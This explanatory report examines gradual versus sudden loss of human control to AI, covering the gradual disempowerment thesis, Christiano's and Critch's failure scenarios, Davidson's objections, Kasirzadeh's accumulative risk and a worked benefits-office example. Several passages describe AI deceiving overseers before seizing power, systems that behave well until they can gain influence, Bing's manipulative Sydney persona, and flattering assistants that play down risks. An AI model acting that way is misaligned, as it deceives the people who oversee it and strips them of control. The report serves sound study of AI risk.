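# Gradual loss of human control through everyday use of AI

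## What gradual and sudden loss of control mean

Loss of human control is a central worry in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and what might prevent it. The fear is that AI systems will come to decide matters people care about, from who receives medical care to whether humanity survives, and that people will have no way to change the result. Researchers describe two ways this could happen. On the *sudden path*, people lose control through one event or a short series of events, usually after a jump in AI capability. In the standard story, a system far more able than its makers escapes their restraints and seizes power. On the *gradual path*, people lose control without any such event, as they hand over one task after another, mostly for sensible reasons, and come to organize their work around AI doing those tasks.

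People already hand over a good deal to AI. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, by late October, about two months after its launch, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. A personal agent acts for its user as well as answering questions. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI first limited Dots to a $100 plan, then opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

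### Threat models

Gradual and sudden loss of control are two threat models. A threat model, a term from computer security, describes how something could go wrong: what people could lose, what endangers it, and the steps that lead to the harm. The choice of defence depends on the threat model. An engineer who fears a stolen laptop encrypts the disk, while one who fears a bribed administrator makes sure that no single administrator holds all the passwords. Similarly, someone who expects AI to cause a sudden loss of control will want to test the strongest models before release and have a reliable way to shut them off. Someone who expects a gradual loss may care more about how many officials can still do their jobs when the software is down.

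*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. (In the last sense, a 1% chance of bad medical advice that costs $500,000 on average is a risk of $5,000 per consultation.) A threat model concerns the second of these, the cause. Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% but disagree completely about what would cause it, and then much of what one proposes will look useless to the other.

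### Delegation, oversight and two kinds of control

*Delegation* means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or change it. More delegation does not necessarily mean less oversight. An accountant who lets software add up the columns, for example, may well use the time saved to find an invoice that someone entered twice.

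Control can also be formal or effective. *Formal control* is the legal or organisational right to decide, whether or not it changes outcomes. *Effective control* is the power to change an outcome in practice, including the knowledge and time needed to use that power. For example, the driver of a fast car has the right to brake but may be unable to stop before hitting a wall. The distinction dates back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener disputed the belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have built. He granted that they can in theory, but argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, by which time criticism is too late to help.

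Speed is only part of the problem. Wiener argued that even when some human action could change the machine's course, people may lack the information that would tell them to take it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients fall over because their muscles, though they work, send back no sense of where the limbs are.

Users have considerable formal control over dots, OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they choose what the agent may do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. Their effective control varies with the task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a refund request in which the agent notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts the claim once the user approves. The user can check all of that in a minute or two. Another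 use is watching for apartments that fit a budget. Here the user sees the apartments on the shortlist but never learns of a good one that the agent passed over, so the right to pause is less useful because nothing would prompt the user to exercise it.

### The benefits office

The same problem arises in larger institutions, where more is at stake. For example, a city office that decides who receives housing benefit might adopt software in five stages.

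| Stage | What the software does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts letters to claimants | Decide every case, correct the letters and send them |
| 2 | Also ranks cases by urgency | Decide every case, in the software's order |
| 3 | Also recommends a decision in each case | Approve the recommendation by default |
| 4 | Decides each case | Check a sample of decisions afterwards |
| 5 | Decides each case, while a second model hears appeals | Check a sample of decisions afterwards |

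At stage 3, a person can keep formal control over decisions while losing effective control over most of them. Suppose a caseworker used to decide 12 claims in an eight-hour day, spending forty minutes on each. She now receives 120 software recommendations a day, which leaves four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes twenty minutes, she can read at most 24 files, so at least 96 claimants get whatever the software proposed. She still signs all 120 decisions and has the same legal powers as the year before, but those powers make no difference in at least four out of five cases.

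At stage 2, the caseworker can still close the gap herself. One could put the break here, since ranking already affects people and a family at the bottom of the list waits longer for its rent money. But only habit stops her from pulling that family's file, and when she does, she decides it on her own reading. At stage 3, she can close the gap only if someone gives her more hours or fewer cases. The break therefore depends on the workload and the default as much as on the software. An office with the same program might have no significant gap if it gave her 20 recommendations a day and required a written reason for each approval.

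At stage 4 the office gives up some formal control as well. Officials no longer decide individual claims, though the city keeps the right to overturn a decision or scrap the system. The office's remaining effective control depends on the sample of decisions that staff check. If the software makes 2,000 decisions a week and a fault in the program affects one claim in a hundred, the fault harms 20 households a week. If staff check 100 decisions a week at random, they will see one of those 20 cases on average, and in more than a third of weeks they will see none. Even a diligent checker could take a month or two to see a pattern, assuming she recognises the mistakes she comes across.

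Appeals used to make up for some of that weakness, because claimants know things about their own lives that no sample check will find. At stage 5, a second model reviews their objections, and a person sees them only if someone goes looking. If both models were trained on the same old case files, the second may repeat the first one's errors.

The stages measure only delegation, so a higher stage does not necessarily mean less control. A stage 4 office with careful audits and staff who still know how to decide a claim may have more effective control than a paper office with a two-year backlog and files nobody can find. The ability to go back is separate from both delegation and control. At stage 3, a manager can turn off the recommendations and the staff will carry on more slowly. At stage 5, once the experienced caseworkers have retired and the city has spent their salaries elsewhere, turning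 off the system stops the payments. *Lock-in* is a state in which returning to an earlier arrangement has become impractical or impossible.

### Four questions that people often merge

"Gradual" and "sudden" should describe only how fast people lose control. People arguing about AI risk often conflate that speed with how fast AI capability grows, how visible the loss of control is, and whether anyone can reverse it.

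People can lose control gradually even when AI capability jumps suddenly. Within a single year, the office's supplier might go from a program that drafts passable letters to one that handles a whole claim better than the senior caseworker. The office may barely change at first, because the law requires an official to decide each claim, purchasing takes two years, and the union objects. It then moves up one stage every few years, so a jump in capability that took months leads to a loss of control that takes a decade or more.

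Control can also be lost suddenly without any technical progress. Suppose the software has not improved in five years, but the city is short of money and dismisses two thirds of the caseworkers in one budget. It then goes from stage 2 to stage 4 overnight, on the first of April. Wiener saw that this does not require superior intelligence, because a machine that is merely faster than people can act before they have time to judge what it is doing. So the plentiful evidence in late 2026 that AI is improving quickly does not by itself favour the sudden path, and a plateau in AI progress would not rule that path out.

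The visibility of a loss of control also varies independently of its speed. A seizure of power by an AI system might be obvious to everyone within the hour, or it might follow a long period in which the system deceived its overseers. A slow loss can be hard to see because the usual indicators improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that keeps growing, with people well off in absolute terms, while the human share of economic decisions shrinks. In the benefits office, waiting times fall and fewer complaints reach a manager, partly because the second model is closing them.

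The speed of a loss of control is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. If a faulty update stops every payment on a Friday, the whole city knows by Monday, and the office can restore the old version by Wednesday. That loss of control is fast, visible and entirely reversible. The slide to stage 5 has none of these features. Kulveit and colleagues fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. That claim needs its own argument, because a slow loss would ordinarily give people more time to turn back. A claim that a sudden loss is irreversible must also explain why people could not recover from it as they do from most disasters.

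### From Butler to Ord

The idea of gradual loss of control is older than the idea of sudden loss. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were breeding their own successors. He described this happening without a crisis, writing that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them" as more people spent their working lives tending machines. He predicted that humans would become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and that the machines would probably treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them.

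Butler proposed, with mock solemnity, that every machine be destroyed at once. If readers replied that this was impossible, he said, that proved their servitude had already begun. This is a clever argument about lock-in, made a century and a half ago, but it proves less than Butler suggests. Dependence makes a loss of control harder to undo, but it is not itself a loss of control. A modern city cannot do without water mains, yet its council still decides where the pipes go and what the water costs.

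Wiener took up Butler's prediction in 1960 and thought it more serious than it had been in Butler's day, when machines supplied only power. One of Wiener's examples is a slow, entirely commercial failure. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also cited existing programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed them.

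In Kasirzadeh's history, the emphasis then shifts to machines that surpass their makers. Alan Turing had already warned of intelligent machines taking control, and in the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good worried about "ultraintelligent machines". By 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was describing how the makers of the first superintelligent system, meaning one far beyond human ability, might make a single error and give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity. In that scenario, nearly everything depends on one moment. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord built this idea into the term "existential catastrophe", which means one that destroys humanity or its potential for good. He took "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that add up to something bad.

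This definition is tidy and may do no harm, but it tends to settle in advance a question that calls for evidence, since a civilisation that lost its future over sixty years, at no identifiable moment, would have lost just as much. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings an unrecoverable collapse. This second path is mostly slow but ends quickly, so it does not fit neatly into either the gradual or the sudden category. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process without a trigger, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people once AI replaces the human labour and thought those institutions depend on. In October 2026, CBS News brought this thesis to a general audience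 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which opens with the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

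## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

The thesis of gradual disempowerment starts from the claim, made by Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI takes over the work, institutions will no longer need people and may stop treating them well, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

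### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims. Some are empirical premises, which evidence could support or refute. Others are inferences, which are only as sound as the premises and the reasoning that links them. The classification in the right-hand column is this report's, not theirs.

| | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, governments and similar systems broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it | Empirical premise |
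| 2 | People keep these systems in line both by deliberate acts and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought | Empirical premise about causes |
| 3 | If the systems rely less on people, people will have less influence over them, and the results may drift from what people want | Inference |
| 4 | Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Empirical premise (such rewards exist) and a prediction |
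| 5 | The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse | Empirical premise |
| 6 | If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive | Inference |

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit steering" to mean deliberate attempts to influence institutions, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company, or paying extra for eggs from a farm one approves of. Implicit steering happens without that intention. A nurse who works for the wages also gives the hospital a reason to keep her healthy and the city a reason to run a bus there. Officials steer implicitly too, because a law reaches the public only through people who can use their judgment. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, may read a harsh rule generously when a family is about to lose its home.

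Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit steering is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". For the same reason, it is hard to test. Being needed is not enough to protect people. Slave owners needed their slaves, and the North Korean state needs its farmers and soldiers. People seem to be safer when they can withhold what others need, by quitting, emigrating or refusing to shoot. Duvenaud's version of the argument allows for this, because he says that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth. This premise is narrower and more believable than the claim that institutions serve those they need.

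Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will make institutions stop relying on people, because a company or country that keeps people in jobs AI does better will lose to one that does not. None of the six claims covers this step, and the whole forecast depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. The researchers published a version of the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as a position paper, which can argue for a view without reporting an experiment.

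### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces). About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues call remarkably stable for over a century. Both figures come from sources they consulted in 2024, and they overlap because wages pay for much of the spending. In this economy, people mostly make things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work.

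If her wages disappear, the coffee trade loses a customer unless she gets money some other way, such as from shares or a state income. So a fall in labour's share of income to zero would not by itself end consumer spending. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but say that household buying power would shrink "without unprecedented changes in redistribution".

The standard economic reason to doubt that wages would disappear is that people will be less far behind machines at some tasks than at others, even if machines do everything better. In principle, somebody should therefore hire them at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that hiring a person costs more than the wage. Employers would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because children are unreliable and somebody has to watch them. He expects employers whose businesses are built around fast machines to see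 adults the same way.

Rising wages would not show that the danger had passed. Kulveit and colleagues chart a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills before AI can do the work. A student who thinks software will read X-rays in ten years may not train as a radiologist, and a hospital that cannot find radiologists then has another reason to buy the software.

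Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and values as things that compete to spread and that until now have needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community tended to die out with it. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval sect that he says rejected both violence and sex, though a crusade against them was also a major cause of their disappearance. AI systems can now write, pass on and respond to culture, so an idea might spread widely even if it did not benefit the people who held it.

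Kulveit and colleagues offer one early case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. This shows a pattern spreading through machines without anyone planning it. But the behaviour did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

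Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, doubts that the cultural argument works on its own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he grants that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will still decide what to pay for as long as they hold the money. He also expects that people harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly, and that others will prefer to copy those who are flourishing. If he is right, whether people lose control of culture depends largely on whether they lose economic power.

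There is more historical evidence about governments. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also needed police and officials to carry out orders, and these people could refuse. The best comparison for a government without such needs is a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Collins summarizes their argument in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*: "If states and companies don't need people, they won't care about them."

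The oil comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so oil money does not undo well-established institutions. But even the richest oil state has needed human police, soldiers and clerks. AI could replace many of them as well, which no country has experienced.

### Richer people with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. One is *relative disempowerment*, in which the economy grows while people have less and less say in it. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They have twice as much as before, but four dollars in five go to purposes they did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial parallel in many Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever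 while the cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. This could happen if demand from machines raised the price of things people need. If the price of land and energy rose fivefold in the example above, people with twice their earlier income could afford only 40% as much of either as before.

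Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, and then trouble once growth makes some basic resource scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same land and sunlight to run millions of digital minds. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that machines could expand into space and leave people the Earth while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. Monkeys in a forest beside a city may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest, but not if each new household wants to clear just a little more land.

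Duvenaud acknowledges that this is the weakest part of the argument. He has no decisive explanation for why people could not keep collecting a small income forever. The claim that people would lose relative power is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that they would starve or die out.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to make up for the failure of another only shifts the burden. If wages vanished, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People who used to support the government through their taxes would then depend on it for their rent. Keeping the economy working for them would depend on keeping the government working for them, just when it needed them less. In a city where few people earned wages, the benefits office would pay for most of the housing, and a fault in its software would matter far more than it does now.

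The other remedies have similar problems. A state that regulates AI-made culture gains power over what its voters see and hear. Giving voters more power instead would leave the state more exposed to any effect AI-made culture had on their opinions. Institutions have also never influenced one another only in helpful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking.

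Duvenaud added that politics would become harsher if everyone lived on public money. People with no other way to improve their income would campaign full time for a larger payment, often at each other's expense, and a government that could not cope might restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their power because they were using it so effectively. Duvenaud agreed that this was his view, and conceded that the contest need not be zero-sum, because everyone could campaign together for a larger total.

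Pensioners are a difficult case for this part of the argument. Most do no paid work and many live largely on public money, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. A defender could reply that pensioners have working children, and that the vote has been secure only in countries that needed their working population. If so, dependence on the state takes away people's influence only after some further change has made their votes worth less.

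### Christiano and Critch

Two earlier accounts reach a similar conclusion from different starting points. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave one in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep those that work. For example, a system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to train it to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because people can't quickly measure whether it succeeded.

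Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency, in a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". A police force using AI might reduce reported crime, at first by preventing crimes and later by suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for people to work out, and they would hand that work to AI as well, again with a measurable target. Meanwhile people would be growing richer, and experts would sincerely disagree about whether anything was wrong.

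The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden loss of control. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for themselves, and these would behave well while good behaviour was the best way to gain it. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together when people could no longer recover without them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for the view that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but that view fits only the first half of the essay. He also presents both halves as what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues go further and claim that people could lose control even if researchers succeed.

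Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, emphasised competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Someone may wander off and someone else may take the lead, but the group still arrives.

His main story begins when companies buy software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies close deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other, until firms in materials, construction and utilities form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap and the dismissed workers receive generous retirement packages, so competition authorities that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people agree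 that something has gone wrong, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one company may achieve little, since another can take its place. He argues that governments and companies also need ways to reduce the competition itself.

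The retellings make the idea clear, but Critch chose the endings, so they are not evidence that real competition is so strong. The companies in his story also pursue opaque goals left over from training, so their AI may not have been doing what anyone wanted in the first place. Neither his story nor Christiano's therefore shows whether people would lose control to AI systems that served their users faithfully.

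### A benefits office that cannot keep up

The benefits office has no competitors in the usual sense, but if the next city lets software approve claims by default and pays within two days, newspapers will compare the two cities' waiting times and the council will compare their costs. Meanwhile, claimants will start using AI to fill in their forms, so more of them will apply.

The office is at stage 3, so its staff review the software's recommendations. Ten of them each spend seven hours a day on this, and a proper check takes ten minutes now that the software lays out the evidence. Each can therefore check 42 cases a day, and all ten can check 420, which is exactly the number that arrive. The number of cases then doubles every year while the number of staff stays the same.

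| | Cases a day | Share reviewed, at ten minutes each | Minutes per case, if staff review all | Staff needed to review all properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 420 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| After one year | 840 | 50% | 5 | 20 |
| After two years | 1,680 | 25% | 2.5 | 40 |
| After three years | 3,360 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 80 |

By the third year the manager has to choose between checking some files thoroughly and checking all of them briefly. If her staff keep spending ten minutes on each file they check and pick files at random, they will still see a fault that affects one claim in a hundred about four times a day, as often as before. That lets the office notice the fault, but 2,940 claimants a day get a decision that nobody has checked. If the staff spread their time evenly, each file gets 75 seconds and a signature, which a manager who has to answer to the newspapers may well prefer.

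She could ask for 70 more caseworkers, but the council would point to the city next door. No one in the office has decided to give up control, and each year's adjustment looks sensible compared with the alternative. The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem describes the same pattern in business. The first firms to adopt AI do well, which encourages the rest to adopt it. If a board later tries to overrule its AI, the share price may plunge because the AI had the better strategy.

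The result depends heavily on the doubling. If the volume grew by 10% a year, the same ten people could still properly check about 75% of cases after three years. Better tools might also speed up the checks, and if the time for a proper check halved every year, the staff would never fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect AI work to be too fast, large and complex for people to check decisions at the rate AI makes them.

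### Would faithful AI warn people in time?

A truthful AI system that worked for its user's interests should be able to foresee all this. It could warn the manager that within three years her staff would be signing decisions they had not read, and it could give a voter or a president a similar warning. Davidson develops this objection in detail, in notes he calls very rough, starting with ownership. If AI takes all the jobs, the income goes to the AI's human owners. An owner can compete by letting AI run the whole business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems one day earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

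Duvenaud replies that owners can lose control. The English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples are a fair warning to anyone who plans to live on dividends in an economy they no longer understand. But the aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, so the examples do not show how all human owners could lose out together.

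Davidson next considers the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. Faithful AI could give each of them a brilliant adviser who would warn that the present course ends in their own loss of power, and he thinks so small a group could reach an agreement. Duvenaud accepts much of this and calls faithful AI the biggest reason for hope. In an online discussion of the paper, he granted that making AI follow its designers' intentions might be enough. But he has doubts, because people often see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, as they did before the First World War. Similarly, companies grow more bureaucratic while everyone inside complains about it. Makers of clickbait already know what they are making, and giving each of them a faithful AI would not change which videos get the most views.

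Davidson thinks the rivals would probably face an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. Suppose two companies decide each year whether to keep people in charge of major decisions. If both do, each earns 3, and if neither does, each earns 1. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. In a single year, each company earns more by not keeping people in charge, whatever the other does, so neither keeps them and each earns 1.

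If the companies deal with each other over many years, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Let *d* be the value a company places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement brings 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The agreement holds when *d* is at least one half. Most companies value next year's money more highly than that, so Davidson's optimism looks reasonable.

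But the calculation assumes that the cheated company survives to retaliate. If a one-year lead drives it out of business and leaves the cheat earning 5 every year, cheating is more profitable at any value of *d*. The agreement is also harder to keep if cheating is hard to detect or if there are hundreds of companies. Davidson expects a handful of players who deal with each other repeatedly, while Duvenaud expects competition on many levels, between firms, between countries, and between the factions inside them. Neither has shown which expectation is more accurate.

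Another reply is that most people may never get a faithful AI. Almost everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but governments may also want it to refuse to organise a very effective protest. Duvenaud imagines that governments would keep fully obedient systems for themselves while the public got "hobbled civilian versions". A citizen's AI might then be honest about everything except how to take power back from the people who restricted it.

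People might also choose not to listen. Davidson himself develops this possibility in trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and their systems do not seek power but are not fully faithful either. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. A few companies sell a truthful product, but most people take its warnings as an attack on their status. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts it could last, because millions of very capable AI systems would meanwhile be working to make AI more faithful.

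These replies do more to explain how most people could lose power than how everyone could. Davidson guesses that, if AI is faithful, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that was not faithful after all. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also warns that a group with a near-monopoly on highly capable, obedient AI could have more power than any technology gives anyone today, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. It may matter little to a family refused housing benefit whether a dozen people control the system that refused them or nobody does. But it matters a lot for the remedy, because a small group that still holds power can, at least in principle, be persuaded, voted out or overthrown.

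Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all. A faithful system that made better decisions than its owner might bring about more of what she wanted, and so increase her effective control. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer when competition rewards something other than what people want, because each system could then follow its instructions while the overall result got worse. But they do not say how large that gap would be or what it would cost to keep people in charge. They propose ways to measure human influence but do not yet have the measurements, and their reliance on competition leaves them open to the charge of technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how societies turn out.

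### Personal estimates of the risk

Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that he puts the probability of "doom" at 70% to 80%. This is his personal judgment, not the result of a model or survey. By doom he means that almost everything he values is gone by 2100, whether through sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose influence bit by bit until much of the military is automated, then quickly lose the rest to a coup or an AI system.

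The estimate also depends on his values. Duvenaud expects competition to replace people with beings that care about growth and little else, and he counts that as doom even if some of them have interesting lives. He says his figure would fall to 5% or 10% if he regarded a future shaped by competition as good, so someone who shared all his forecasts but not his values could give an estimate about a tenth as high.

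Critch has also published an estimate, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance, on top of the other risks he saw, that gradually ceding control to AI would lead to human extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. His figure covers only extinction after a gradual handover, so he and Duvenaud were estimating different things.

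## The argument that small harms build up to a collapse

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anything breaking down. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another slow path that involves many breakdowns.

Her accumulative hypothesis is that small harms weaken society's ability to absorb shocks "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse," whereas the decisive hypothesis places the danger in abrupt events that wipe out humanity or permanently reduce its potential. Someone could accept that AI harms add up and make society more fragile and still doubt that a collapse would be permanent.

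Kasirzadeh's main example of the decisive hypothesis is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more paperclips, and removes the people who might switch it off. One system causes all the damage, and each gain in power makes the next one easier. On the accumulative path, by contrast, many ordinary AI systems do separate damage in different parts of society, and the danger comes from how those harms interact.

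### From small faults to a blackout

Kasirzadeh takes her causal chain from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The chain starts with a perturbation, which may be as small as a software bug in one AI model. The fault spreads to other programs that rely on the model's output. It then grows, either because each program adds its own errors or because the effects feed back on their cause. In one example of feedback, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally the system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

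She illustrates the chain with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, people can no longer tell real evidence from fake, even in messages that seem to come from friends. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

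Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI errors that had been tolerable now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

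The scenario shows how trouble could spread, but it is weak evidence that the earlier harms mattered. Kasirzadeh argues that a fragile society could fall to "a modest perturbation", but a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents is not modest and might devastate a healthy society too. A better test would use a shock that society could survive today but not in 2040. Another weakness, which Jedlička raises in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse.

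### Losing resilience and losing influence

People could lose control of the benefits office in two ways. In the first, which is gradual disempowerment, its software pays every claim on time for thirty years, but no claimant, caseworker or councillor can change who qualifies. In the second, the office dismisses its caseworkers and throws away its paper files, and then a cyberattack takes down the software. Nobody can pay the rents for months, and families lose their homes. In this case people have lost control because nothing works, and no AI system has gained it.

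The two dangers need different measurements. To detect gradual disempowerment, the city would need to know how often a human decision still changes an outcome, while to detect a loss of resilience, it would need to know how quickly payments would resume after a failure. A city could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The defences also differ, since a backup power supply would not give people any influence over a system that keeps running.

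*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six kinds of catastrophe along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and traces a path from hazard to harm for each. It describes sudden loss of control as involving a single AI system and a linear chain of causes. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents, and is non-linear, so small failures can interact and cause damage far out of proportion to any one of them.

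Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh does, with weakening resilience and a critical event. But the path he describes follows Kulveit and colleagues. Capable AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who eventually cannot afford basic necessities, and nothing like a blackout occurs along the way. His historical precedent is a 2010 stock market crash that reversed within half an hour, so it illustrates a sudden failure after years of automation better than it does a lasting loss of control.

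Chin's model is more useful for deciding where to intervene. He would mainly act early to prevent a sudden loss of control, by halting development before models become too dangerous. Stopping development is harder on the gradual path, because the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which is what most people want. He therefore expects most of the protection to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. He assigns no probabilities, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely a gradual loss of control is.

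### How slow change can end abruptly

A standard equation for tipping points shows how a slow decline could end in a collapse. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, use it in work inspired by models of the climate, and note that similar behaviour occurs in finance and politics:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³

Let *x* be the state of an institution, such as the benefits office, and *a* the support it gets from outside, such as money and trained recruits. A negative *a* means a steady drain. The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. The *x* term makes success and failure reinforce themselves. An office that pays on time keeps its experienced staff, who keep it paying on time. A failing office loses them and gets worse. The *x*³ term stops *x* from rising or falling without limit.

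When *a* is 0, the office can settle at 1 (healthy) or −1 (failing), and the dividing line is at 0. If a shock pushes the office below that line, it slides to −1; otherwise it climbs back to 1. As support falls, the healthy state gets slightly worse and the dividing line rises towards it.

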